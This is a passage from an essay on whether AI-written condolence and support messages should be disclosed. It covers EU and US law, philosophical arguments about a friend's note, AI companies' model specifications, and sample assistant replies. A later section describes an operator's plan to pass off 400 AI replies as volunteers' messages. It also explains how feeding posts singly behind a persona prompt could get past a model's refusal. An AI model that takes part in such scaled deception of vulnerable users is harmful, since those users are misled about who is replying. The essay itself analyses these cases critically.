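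Consumer-protection law can also require disclosure. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a service. The European Commission says AI may be an essential characteristic of services such as companion apps and virtual coaching, in which case the business must disclose it before a consumer signs a contract. The Commission doesn't discuss volunteers who send AI-drafted messages, but the same reasoning could apply to them.

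Suppose a paid platform advertises "real people who truly get you", as Koko's introduction on Discord did, while a model writes most of the replies. Users could argue that they were paying mainly for human authorship. The platform could answer that a real person read every post and chose every reply. That defence would be much weaker if the platform's logs recorded volunteers sending drafts two seconds after they appeared. It would be harder to challenge a platform that promised only "support from our community", or one whose volunteers secretly pasted in text from elsewhere.

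In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act and state laws also prohibit deceptive business practices, so a similar argument could be made there. In either place, the argument would be harder to make against a free service run by a nonprofit, as Koko was, than against a paid app.

### A friend, and why chatbot laws miss the message

The friend has no duty under any of these laws. He isn't a licensed therapist or a clinic, and the AI Act excludes people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment kept this exclusion. The Commission gives the example of a personal Christmas card that contains a deep fake. The AI system's provider must mark the image, but the sender doesn't have to label it. The same is true of AI-written condolence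 messages.

Many American states have passed laws on chatbots and mental health, but these laws don't address AI-written messages between people. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. An app company's survey, Moen (2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, includes Utah but not Colorado or Maine among states with laws aimed at such chatbots, counting only laws available from official sources. Moen also found twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help. California's law requires platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot and not a human, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

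These laws protect the person talking to the chatbot. When the friend asks a model for help with his reply, any reminder that he is using AI appears on his screen, and he already knows it. The woman who receives his text never opens the app, and a rule about what the chatbot must disclose to its user doesn't require that user to tell anyone else. A ban on AI therapy doesn't cover her either, because nobody has offered her therapy.

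The rules are different if an AI agent replies to her by itself. The Commission's guidelines cover agents that manage correspondence, and require providers to design them to disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent. An agent that sent condolences without the friend's involvement would have to identify itself, perhaps with a label at the top of the email. The friend would still have no duty to her under the AI Act, and he could avoid the label by reading the same message and sending it himself.

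### Deliberate permission and open questions

Some of these gaps are deliberate. California's legislators exempted messages that a clinician has reviewed, so a clinic that relies on the exemption is using the law as intended. The EU also chose to exclude people's private use of AI and to require visible labels only on certain text meant for the public.

The Illinois exemption for peer support is weaker evidence that legislators approved of AI-written support. The Act's stated purpose includes respect for "individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support", so legislators evidently wanted unlicensed people to remain free to help one another. There is no sign in the text that they considered whether a model should write the messages, or whether the recipient should know.

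The wording leaves other questions open. An Illinois therapist can't be sure whether reviewing an AI draft makes it lawful to send, and a California nurse can't tell from AB 3030 how much attention counts as review. It is also unclear whether a platform that promises human support is promising that humans write the messages. Regulators or courts could answer all these questions without a new statute.

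## Does the writer of a condolence note owe the recipient disclosure?

A friend can legally send an AI-written condolence note without mentioning the model. Whether he has a moral duty to tell the grieving person depends on how he used the model.

Suppose Ruth texts her old friend Ben: "Dad died on Tuesday. We hadn't spoken since Christmas and I can't stop thinking about it." Ben knew her father, who taught him to drive. His reply includes the sentence "I'm sure he knew how much you loved him." He might have produced the reply in four ways:

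- Corrected note: Ben writes it himself and has a model fix the spelling.
- Written-up note: Ben types rough notes ("so sorry. he never shouted even when i hit the gate. sure he knew you loved him. free all weekend") and has a model turn them into prose.
- Read draft: Ben pastes Ruth's message into a model and asks for a reply. He reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it unchanged.
- Unread draft: Ben does the same, but sends the draft without reading it.

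Ruth can't reliably tell from the text which of these she has received.

### Misleading without lying

Philosophers were arguing about automated affection long before ChatGPT. Evan Selinger's *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths* (2014) criticised BroApp, a phone app that sent scheduled texts to a man's girlfriend on his behalf. The app included 12 ready-made messages and stopped sending them in places such as her home, where a text from him would have revealed the automation. Selinger thought the app might be a parody but took its makers' reasoning seriously. He objected, among other things, that such apps are deceptive because they treat the honesty that partners owe each other as an obstacle.

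John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), argues that some deception in a relationship is justifiable, as with white lies, and that automation doesn't deceive anyone by itself, because deception usually requires an intention to mislead. He imagines dictating a week's affectionate messages to a phone assistant, which sends them to a partner at random times. If the feelings are real, the partner hasn't necessarily been deceived.

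This defence works for the corrected note and fairly well for the written-up one. It works less well for the two drafts, since Ben didn't dictate them.

People can mislead without lying, so Ben may mislead Ruth even though he never claimed to have written the note. In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant gives the example of a man who packs his bags so that others will think he is going on a journey. Unlike that man, Ben may not be trying to fool anyone, and may never have thought about what Ruth would assume. But if he does think about it, he will realise that she assumes the person who signed a personal note also wrote it. He is then letting her believe something false that he could correct in a sentence.

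How much she gets wrong depends on how Ben used the AI. If it only corrected his note, she is right that he found the words. If it wrote up his thoughts, she is right about the thoughts but wrong about much of the wording. If it drafted the note and Ben read it before sending it, she is wrong about both, although he does agree with what it says. If he sent the draft unread, she thinks he is sure that her father knew she loved him, when he doesn't know the note says so.

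Sincerity is separate from authorship. J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) treats condoling as something people do by speaking, which is insincere when they feel no sympathy. By that standard, Ben's condolences to Ruth are sincere if he feels sympathy for her, even if he didn't choose the words. But he can't sincerely assert a sentence he hasn't read, however sorry he is.

*Authenticity*, a lesson in The Bullshit Machines, an online course on language models, takes a stricter view of apologies. It argues that a model cannot apologise because it feels no remorse, and that a person who passes off its words as their own undermines the apology's sincerity. If Ben means every word, it seems more accurate to say that his sympathy is sincere but that he has not been fully honest about who wrote the note.

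Ben's position gets worse if Ruth thanks him. Danaher describes a man whose partner asks whether he has done the vacuuming. He proudly says yes, although a robot did it, and so misleads her about his effort. Ruth might write, "Nobody else found the right words." She hasn't asked Ben anything, but if he sent either draft and replies "I'm glad it helped," he is accepting credit for finding those words.

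### The value of Ben's attention

Selinger's other complaint is harder to answer. He argues that committing to someone means promising to notice their needs and respond to signs of distress, which is different from appearing to do so. He was responding to BroApp's makers, who had argued that a girlfriend would be happy because she would see her boyfriend as more engaged. The Dish's *Fake Affection?* (2014) quotes the passage.

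Danaher calls a version of this objection formidable. Some messages matter mainly because the other person is thinking of you at that moment. Others, such as a text to say that you have arrived safely, matter for the information they contain. Many messages have both kinds of value, and Danaher recommends that the assistant not take over these completely. A condolence note contains almost no information that is new to Ruth, so most of its value must come from Ben's having thought about her.

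Danaher also points out that people often express affection without thinking. If a man says "I love you" back automatically, it is hard to see why sending it through an app would be worse. Ben could also type "so sorry for your loss" while waiting for a bus. But Ruth can see that those five stock words took little thought, whereas four considerate sentences would suggest that Ben had thought hard about her. He is therefore much more likely to mislead her if he sends a draft like that without reading it.

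A condolence note can be attentive even if it took little effort to write. In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, a paper about couples who use ChatGPT to settle quarrels, Battisti (2025) notes that some people need little effort because they are good at such conversations. A friend who writes a lovely note in two minutes has done nothing wrong, and a struggling writer who turns to a model may also do so because he cares.

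Battisti argues that some duties can't be handed to anyone else. A man who is bad at mowing the lawn can pay a gardener, because his partner only wants the lawn mown. But if her sister dies and he pays a psychologist to console her, he has failed her even if the psychologist does it better, because she wanted comfort from him. Battisti calls duties like consoling a grieving loved one authenticity-based obligations. They depend on what the two people can reasonably expect of each other, and may exist between friends as well as couples.

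If Battisti is right, disclosure doesn't fully solve Ben's problem. Battisti compares this to a student using a cheat sheet in an exam. The main wrong is using the sheet, not hiding it, and admitting to it would not make the exam fair. Similarly, Ben could tell Ruth that a model wrote the note and still not have consoled her himself, which is roughly how students saw the Vanderbilt email. But disclosure would still help her, because she has no reason to ask for Ben's own words if she thinks she already has them.

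Ben gives Ruth this attention in both the corrected note and the written-up one, because he has worked out what he wants to tell her. If he sends a draft he has read, he has at least considered her message and judged an answer to it. If he sends the draft unread, he has noticed only that she needs a reply.

### What Ruth might rely on

Ruth may also act on what the note says. Since Ben knew her father, she could reasonably take "I'm sure he knew how much you loved him" as evidence, repeat it to her brother and blame herself a little less. If the sentence comes from Ben's rough notes, she is relying on something he believes. If the AI wrote it and Ben agreed with it when he read the draft, it is weaker evidence, because it is easy to agree with a kind sentence, and he might have hesitated if she had asked him directly. If he never read it, it gives her no evidence.

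*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, argues more generally that people should not share a model's text as if someone wrote it, because readers care mainly about the thinking that produced the words, and a model's text has no human thinking behind it. A commenter objected that the thesis should be limited to certain kinds of text. That seems right, since a bus timetable is equally useful whether a person or a model wrote it.

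Kodsi takes nearly the opposite view, according to Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*. On this view, people write to communicate, so whether a sentence is true or useful matters more than who first wrote it. But Kodsi allows that a narrow range of writing is self-expression, and that range probably includes condolence notes.

Which kind of help matters depends on what the reader infers from the writing. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* thought an admissions officer should have the right to know whether an applicant can manage grammar and spelling. Ruth is much less likely to judge Ben's spelling than to draw conclusions about what he remembers of her father and how well he understands her.

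Those conclusions can lead to expectations. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that we must take care not to give people false expectations about what we will do if they could lose a good deal by relying on those expectations. A note that addresses Ruth's guilt about the months of silence suggests that she can talk to Ben about it. If she rings him that night and he doesn't know what she means, he has let her down at a bad time.

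This worry is fairly weak for one note between old friends, because Ruth has years of other evidence about Ben and will soon see whether he comes to the funeral. It is stronger for a new friend, or for someone like the husband who had ChatGPT write his cards and apologies for months.

Ruth might also feel more cared for than the facts justify. Pruss (2026), in *AI and emotion*, imagines a pill that gives people the warm glow of having done a good deed when they haven't. Pruss thinks it is wrong to deliberately cause morally important emotions, in oneself or others, that don't fit the situation. If Ben really cares about Ruth, her feeling fits, whoever wrote the note. If he doesn't, a model has helped him give her a feeling that doesn't fit. Pruss thinks taking the pill is wrong even for someone who knows the glow is unearned, so on this view disclosure might not excuse Ben in that case either.

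### Whether shared authorship is enough

Philosophers disagree most about the written-up note. Battisti holds that a message is authentic to its recipient only if the sender goes through the thinking and feeling that produce it, and the message fits the person the recipient has come to know. A model that had read all of Ben's old texts could imitate his style well enough to meet the second condition, but Ben would still not have done the thinking.

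Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, replies that a sender who uses a model reflectively can be a co-author of the message. They adjust the request, change the result and perhaps find words they would otherwise have lacked. Lavazza also borrows Kant's idea that an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty. Someone who is bad at comforting people, but uses a model because they feel they ought to write, would then deserve some praise.

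Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, accepts that co-authorship can help a relationship and, if the sender is open about it, show commitment, but objects that the recipient can't tell which parts came from the sender. Battisti would therefore limit the model to a proofreader's work, such as correcting typos, translating, or pointing out where a partner might misunderstand.

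Battisti's point about telling the contributions apart is good, but it matters less for Ben's rough notes than for a long exchange with a model. The gate, the offer of the weekend and the belief about her father all came from him. A model could still add to them, and if it turned "sure he knew you loved him" into "he often told me how proud he was of you", Ben would have to take that out. The written-up note is defensible only if he checks that he still means everything in it.

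### Ruth's message and the model

In both draft versions, Ben gives the company that runs his chatbot what Ruth told him about the months of silence. Telling her afterwards can't undo that, though she could then be more careful about what she texts him and ask him to delete the chat. Ben therefore owes it to her either to ask before he pastes her message or to leave it out. Asking her that week would be unkind, so he should leave it out.

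This problem doesn't depend on how much of the note the model writes. If Ben only asked it to correct his own note but pasted in Ruth's message for context, he could still share what she told him in confidence. Even his rough notes could reveal it if he mentioned Christmas.

Ben might fairly answer that people often discuss their friends' troubles. Ruth would hardly be surprised if he asked his wife what to say. Battisti notes that a person may even have privacy reasons to prefer that a partner consult ChatGPT instead of a friend, and Ruth may feel the same, since she won't see anyone from the company at the funeral. But while she has some idea of whom Ben talks to and whether they gossip, she probably doesn't know which company has her message, how long it will keep it or what it will use it for. Wang and Luppi describe the model in such cases as a third party the person did not choose.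 A model that runs entirely on Ben's computer would avoid most of this difficulty.

### Cards, poems and helpful friends

People have long used other people's words to offer condolences. Ben could buy a card with a printed verse, copy out a poem, or call a friend who is good at writing condolences. One Reddit user in Wang and Luppi's collection compares using AI to picking out a nice greeting card, where the thought is what counts.

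Ruth can see that the card's verse is printed, so she gives Ben credit for choosing the card and for whatever he adds by hand. The same is true of a poem if he names the poet or she recognises it. If he copied out an obscure poem and let her think it was his, he would mislead her much as he does with the draft he read. A model's text usually has no such sign of its source. *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication* (Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar observation that models take over drafting and advising without clearly signalling it. The card is therefore a much better argument for using AI openly than for hiding it.

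Readers expect some writing to be second-hand even when they aren't told. A Prindle Institute essay (2023) on what it calls emotional writing, such as apologies and offers of support, argues that the lack of a human author is not the main concern. A university administrator normally drafts a letter after a tragedy by consulting similar letters, which is not so different from what ChatGPT does. Ruth would probably expect this if Ben were her head of department and wrote on the department's behalf, but she expects a note from him as a friend to be his own.

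At the other extreme, Thomson, drawing on Battisti, thinks that anyone who has a model write a birthday card presents a fake version of themselves (quoted in The Common Reader's *Writing is Like Making Love*). That seems too strong for a card with a joke about turning forty.

The helpful friend is a closer comparison, because Ruth wouldn't see that help either. Battisti distinguishes a friend who asks questions until Ben understands what he feels from one who tells him what to write. Such questions are fine from a model too. But Battisti thinks a friend who supplies the words raises the same problem as ChatGPT, so the comparison gives us a reason to reconsider the friend's help rather than to excuse the model's. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the man who wrote the letters she believes are Christian's, and she is wronged even though no machine is involved.

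Wang and Luppi think a model's help differs from earlier help in its scale, speed and ease of concealment. Those differences may make secret help more common, but they don't make Ben's single note any worse than Cyrano's letters.

### Senders who need the help

A duty to disclose could be hard on people with dyslexia or limited English. They would have to draw attention to a difficulty that other senders don't have, perhaps every time they wrote. They might stop writing, and their friends would then get no note.

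Much of this help raises no question of disclosure. Battisti doesn't count translation or grammar checking as authorship, and thinks translation may strengthen a relationship between people who don't share a first language. Ben's thoughts remain his own when a model corrects or translates them. If his dyslexia is so severe that he can only dictate fragments, having a model write them up is the natural way for him to write, and Ruth learns more about his feelings from that note than from a text he gave up on.

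The exemption doesn't cover sending an unchecked draft, since software can read the text aloud to a sender with dyslexia or translate it back for one writing in a second language. A sender who wants to mention the help need only say "I had some help with the wording," without explaining why he used it or disclosing a diagnosis.

### Comfort that depends on not knowing

If Ben tells Ruth that he used the model, the note may comfort her less, and she may end up reassuring him about his writing in the week her father died. The first risk varies, since some experiments, including one by Festor and colleagues, found no significant effect of an AI label. The second is harder to avoid because any explanation would turn some of Ruth's attention to Ben.

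Ben could say that he kept quiet for Ruth's sake. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposes testing such excuses by asking whether reasonable people, including those deceived, would accept them if they were made openly. For the written-up note, Ben could tell Ruth, "Everything in it was what I wanted to tell you, and it wasn't the week to talk about software," and she could easily accept that. For the unread draft, he would have to say, "It helped because you thought I'd been thinking about you, and I hadn't," and it is hard to imagine her accepting that.

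The best argument for not disclosing is that we sometimes hide things from bereaved people, and they are often grateful. A nurse may not tell Ruth that her father was frightened at the end, to spare her pain, and the nurse gains nothing by it. Ben, however, is hiding a fact about himself, and Ruth thinks better of him as a result. That gives us reason to distrust his judgment that she is better off not knowing.

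Ben could wait until Ruth's grief has eased to tell her that he used AI. This would spare her the news during the funeral, but by the time he tells her, she may have kept the note or read it to her family, so the news could hurt more.

Ben could also write a worse note himself, which would leave him nothing to hide or explain. In reply to Lavazza, Battisti appeals to Kant's principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Someone who owes an apology therefore owes the one he can manage now, even if ChatGPT could write a better one. The same should hold for condolences. "I'm so sorry. I don't know what to say, but I'm free all weekend" would meet any duty Ben has to console Ruth, so he can't defend hiding ChatGPT's role by claiming that she would otherwise have gone without comfort.

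### Newman's test

In an Associated Press story on ABC News, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggested imagining that you had used AI to write your wedding vows and asking whether you would be comfortable telling your partner. If you would not be, she advised against using it.

Ben can apply the test before he sends the note. This is particularly useful for privacy, because he can still leave out Ruth's message if he would be uncomfortable telling her that he had pasted it in. Newman also thinks that imperfection is part of what makes personal messages authentic and endearing, which should make it easier for Ben to write his own.

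But the test measures the sender's comfort, which can mislead in both directions. If Ben is ashamed of his spelling, he may fail the test over a harmless correction. If he uses a model for every message he sends, he may feel comfortable about a draft that would hurt Ruth. Danielle Hass, whose experiments found guilt even among experienced AI users, believes guilt shows people when they are wronging someone, but embarrassment can also cause guilt.

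Ben can also pass the test and still mislead Ruth, because he can be willing to tell her without actually doing so. And "I used AI" is much easier to admit than "I didn't read it." The test works better if he describes exactly what he did and asks himself how she would feel if she found out by accident. Ruth probably wouldn't mind the corrected note but would be hurt by the unread draft. Ben would have to know her well to predict her reaction to the other two.

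### What each version calls for

| Version | Should Ben tell Ruth unprompted? | A truthful answer if she asks whether he wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected note | No | "Yes." |
| Written-up note | Usually not | "The thoughts are mine, but ChatGPT helped with the wording." |
| Read draft | Yes, if they are close | "ChatGPT wrote it, but I read it and I meant it." |
| Unread draft | Yes, and he should write to her himself | "No. ChatGPT wrote it, and I hadn't read it." |

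In all four versions, Ben has a duty to answer truthfully if Ruth asks. By asking, she shows she wants to know, so he can no longer say he was sparing her a subject she didn't care about. If he lies, she also loses her only practical way of finding out. He should treat warm praise for his choice of words almost like a question.

The read draft calls for disclosure between close friends because the model supplied the content as well as the wording. If Ben told Ruth "I had help with the wording", that would be true of the written-up note but misleading about the read draft. "I didn't know what to say, so I asked ChatGPT, and this is what I'd have wanted to tell you" would be accurate. Anyone who finds that too awkward to send has a good reason to write the note themselves.

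The clearest case is when Ben sends Ruth an AI-written note without reading it, because he can't vouch for words he hasn't seen. Labeling the note as AI-written would correct Ruth's belief about who wrote it, but she still wouldn't have heard from her friend.

People can still reasonably disagree about how close two people must be before it is wrong for the sender not to disclose an AI draft they read before sending. A note from a colleague Ruth barely knows is closer to a signed card, and she may want only the courtesy. People can also disagree about messages between partners that AI wrote up from the sender's notes. Someone who agrees with Battisti will want to know which words came from whom, while someone who agrees with Lavazza will be content that the sender meant them all. Couples and close friends can settle this by talking about it before anyone is grieving.

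## How AI assistants should handle requests to write comforting messages

An AI assistant's response to a request for a comforting message partly affects whether the message includes the sender's own thoughts. Suppose Ben asks for a reply to Ruth, whose father has died. If the assistant returns four finished sentences, Ben can forward them without reading them. If it asks what he remembers of her father, he will probably type a memory that becomes part of the note.

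AI companies use training to influence how their assistants respond to these requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published documents describing how they want their models to behave. The honesty rules in these documents mostly concern what a model itself tells people, so applying them to a note that a user sends under their own name requires some inference.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

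Two of these values, care and honesty, bear on Ruth. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Ruth is affected by the note, so a model has some reason to consider her. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that writes Ben's note at his request hasn't misled him about any of that. Neither description mentions ghostwriting or telling a recipient that AI was used.

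The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a more specific rule. By default, a model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". Ruth is a third party, and the part about withholding mentions only the user, so the rule as worded doesn't require the model to make sure she learns who wrote the note. The part about untrue statements does seem to count against inventing a memory of her father.

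Users can override this default only with an explicit instruction. If Ben asks for "something warm", a model shouldn't take that as permission to make things up.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 rule is therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's current position, though the new wording may differ.

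Two examples in the new version are closer to Ben's request. In one, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, a model could mention that Ruth might value Ben's own words, but should then write the note if he still wants it.

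The other example is about privacy. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, having told it in another conversation that she is pregnant. The message must not mention the pregnancy. This protects the user's own secret, but the rule could easily be extended to other people's secrets. A note from Ben to Ruth's brother would then have to leave out her months of silence unless Ben asked to include them.

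### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Under it, Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, which is a stricter standard than many people set themselves. But the standard applies to sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as true on its own behalf. A persuasive essay requested by a user is a performative assertion, because Claude and the user both know it doesn't express Claude's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of performative assertion.

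A condolence note that Claude writes for Ben to send Ruth is plausibly performative too. Ben and Claude both know that "I" means Ben, and that Claude never met Ruth's father. But Ruth doesn't know Claude was involved. The distinction therefore shows that Claude hasn't lied to Ben, but it doesn't settle whether Claude has helped him mislead Ruth.

Another part of the constitution is more relevant to Ruth. Anthropic wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one works for. It is unclear whether ghostwriting a condolence note would break that standard. Honest people write speeches for politicians and verses for greeting cards, but their audiences usually know such writers exist. The standard applies much more clearly if Ruth asks Ben whether he wrote the note and he wants Claude's help lying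 to her.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027. At most, these provisions suggest that a model shouldn't send condolences without the user's approval. They don't settle what it should write for a user's grieving friend, or whether the friend should know that an AI wrote the message.

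Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative.

Models may not always follow these documents. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It wasn't about comforting messages, but a test of those could count how often a model invents a shared memory, asks what the sender wants to say, or leaves out crisis information when a message mentions suicide.

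### Four policies and their costs

The simplest policy is to write what the user asks for and add no comment. This is quick and treats the user as an adult who can decide what to send. It also suits people with dyslexia or limited English, who may be tired of explaining their difficulty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* contains a general argument for this policy. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level". Few people would want a software company to decide when they must write their own messages of sympathy to friends.

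A request like "write something to my friend, her dad died" contains almost nothing about the friend, the father or the sender, so the model has to fill the message with stock phrases or invented details. The message is also ready to send, so the user can easily send it without reading it.

An assistant could instead ask for details and help the user find the words. Ben would have to think about Ruth to answer, and his answers would become part of the note. Like the PeerPen participants who wrote before they asked for revisions, he would also know what he meant to say and could compare the result with it.

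Questions also have drawbacks. Someone who turns to a model because they don't know what to say may find "What would you like to say?" useless. Five questions in a row make writing a condolence note feel like filling out a form. "What is your friend going through?" prompts the user to reveal more of the friend's private life to the company that runs the model. "What do you remember about her father?" is better, because Ben can answer it from his own memory.

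The assistant usually needs to ask only one question, which it can include with a short draft. If the message is for a close friend, it may be better to ask before drafting, since the user might send the draft as is. Similarly, the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* were happy to use generated text at work, where they wanted to sound polite and avoid mistakes, but mostly not with people close to them.

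A third policy is to suggest disclosure when the stakes are high, but this risks moralising. Suppose a man asks for help writing to his sister after their mother's death. He is grieving too, and a reminder to be transparent about AI would hurt him and do little for his sister. The assistant also seldom knows how close the two people are or how much of the draft the user will keep. If it made the suggestion every time, people would soon skip over it as they do cookie notices. Many would ignore it anyway, since Zhu and Molnar's results show that a sender's reputation benefits from not mentioning AI use.

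Suggesting that the sender disclose the assistant's help is most useful when the recipient relies on the sender having written the message personally. This could be the case when a therapist replies to a client, or when a husband asks the assistant to write his fifth apology this month. "High stakes" should refer to this reliance, not to how emotional the message is. In such cases, the assistant can mention disclosure once, in a sentence, and offer wording that accurately describes its help.

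The strictest policies are to refuse the request or to attach a label such as "written with AI" to the message. Refusing leaves the people who most need help without it, or sends them to a different model. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models also should not refuse a request unless those rules require it, and none of the rules described above clearly requires refusing an ordinary condolence note.

Senders can easily delete a label, and recipients may wrongly take its absence as proof that a person wrote every word. The remaining labels will tend to come from senders who were honest or who never read the draft. Labels might therefore expose some of the worst cases, as the leftover first line did with Hope's therapist. But enforcing a rule this way would be cruel, because a grieving person would learn at a bad moment that her friend hadn't read his own note.

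Writing the message and asking one question seems the best default. The cases below show when an assistant should depart from it.

### A condolence text to a colleague

Suppose a user writes: "Priya on my team lost her brother on Saturday. Can you write a short text from me? Gutted for her." A good response would be:

> "Priya, I'm so sorry about your brother. I'm gutted for you. Please don't feel you have to reply." If you ever met him, or could take some work off her hands this week, I can add that.

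The user gets a usable text immediately. They can ignore the offer below it in a few seconds, or accept it and turn a polite message into a helpful one. Offering to cover Priya's Thursday meeting would probably help her more than better wording.

The draft contains no memories because the user supplied none. A sentence such as "He always sounded like such a kind person" would seem more personal, and the user might leave it in because it is pleasant and probably harmless. Priya might then ask what her brother had said. Invented feelings are harder to spot than invented memories. The draft can use "gutted" because the user said it, but the assistant has no evidence for "I haven't stopped thinking about you since I heard", which is a claim about the user's whole weekend.

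Keeping "gutted" also preserves some of the user's voice. Models tend to change such words to "deeply saddened", which Priya may never have heard this person say. An assistant has less reason to volunteer to imitate the user's style from hundreds of old messages than to keep the words they typed for this one. Imitation could make sentences the user never thought of sound even more like the user's.

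Some assistants leave a gap in the draft, such as "[add a memory of her brother]". This avoids inventing details, but a hurried user may send the message without filling it in, so it is safer to ask the user for the detail outside the draft.

The response doesn't mention disclosure. Priya probably wants to know that her colleagues are thinking of her, and a short text like this implies little about how long the sender spent on it. If the user then said that Priya was their closest friend, the assistant should ask about the friendship before writing any more.

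### A friend who mentions suicide

Suppose a user pastes in a text from a friend, "everyone would be better off without me", and asks for a caring reply. Here the assistant should put safety ahead of the wording:

> Call her now if you can. If she doesn't answer, text her: "I'm really glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? I'm trying to call you." If she has a plan, has already hurt herself or taken something, or you can't reach her and you think she's in danger, call emergency services and tell them where she is. In the US, she can call or text 988 at any time, and you can too if you want advice on helping her. If you're in another country, tell me which one. Do you know whether anyone is with her?

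The question about suicide is blunt because crisis services advise people to ask directly, and research has not found that asking gives someone the idea. A model trained to sound gentle might write "I'm here if you ever want to talk", which leaves the friend to raise the subject again.

The crisis information is mainly for the user. If the message contained only a hotline number, the friend might feel that the user was passing her on to someone else. The user can stay in touch with her while getting advice, and can offer to call the line with her. Hotline numbers differ by country, so the assistant should ask where they are if it doesn't know.

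OpenAI's 2025 commitments for ChatGPT include easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Anthropic wants Claude to direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business using Claude has limited it to a narrower task. Neither commitment specifically covers a user asking on a friend's behalf, but the reason for giving the information is the same.

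The suggested text is short so that the user can check and send it quickly. It promises nothing beyond the call the user is already making. It also leaves out "I know exactly how you feel" and "I've been there", because the friend might ask about it and learn it was false just when she needs to trust someone. One PeerPen participant feared that a suicidal person who discovered an AI-written reply could withdraw further. Because of that risk, the assistant should encourage the user to talk to her in person, but it shouldn't delay the first text.

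The assistant shouldn't delay its help here by raising disclosure or objecting that the user pasted in a private message, though both concerns are real. Once the friend is safe, the assistant can help the user think about what to ask her tomorrow, but leave the wording to the user.

### Hundreds of replies from "volunteers"

Suppose the operator of a peer-support platform uploads 400 unanswered posts. It wants a reply to each one from a volunteer who has been through the same thing, with varied names and styles so that nobody will notice a pattern. A good response would be:

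> I can't write these as volunteers' replies, because the people who posted would believe someone with the same experience had read their posts. I can write replies and state at the start that an automated assistant wrote them. Or I can summarise each post for your volunteers and suggest what they might ask. Some of these people may be at risk of suicide, so I'd start by picking out their posts for a trained person to read today.

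This request goes much further than drafting a message for Ben, a real person who knows Ruth and can decide whether he agrees with the words. Here there is no sender, so nobody feels the sympathy or had the experience described. Even at Koko, volunteers chose whether to send each of GPT-3's drafts. The request to vary the style also shows that the operator expects people to object if they find out.

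The operator has 400 people waiting, and a kind answer from a machine may be better for them than silence. That supports sending openly automated replies. People who don't want one can then keep waiting for a person, as many of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to do.

OpenAI's published rules don't clearly support this refusal. In a 2025 example, a developer tells a model to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI treats complying as correct. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies. One of its red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version, forbids using models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". But the operator could answer that comforting people isn't manipulation. Anthropic's standard against deceiving third parties fits the case better, because the plan depends on a false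 belief about who is replying.

Refusal will often fail in practice. A careful operator would send 400 posts one at a time through its own software, with an instruction such as "You are Jo, a warm peer supporter who has recovered from depression." The model would see only a single post and might treat the job as a role-play or a training exercise. OpenAI acknowledges that a model inside another company's product can't determine whether there is an end user or what that person sees. The AI company can look at the account as a whole, so it is mainly responsible for detecting this kind of use and enforcing its usage policies.

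### A user who wants to deny using AI

Suppose a man used a model to write an apology to his girlfriend, and she has asked whether ChatGPT wrote it. He wants a convincing "no". A good response would be:

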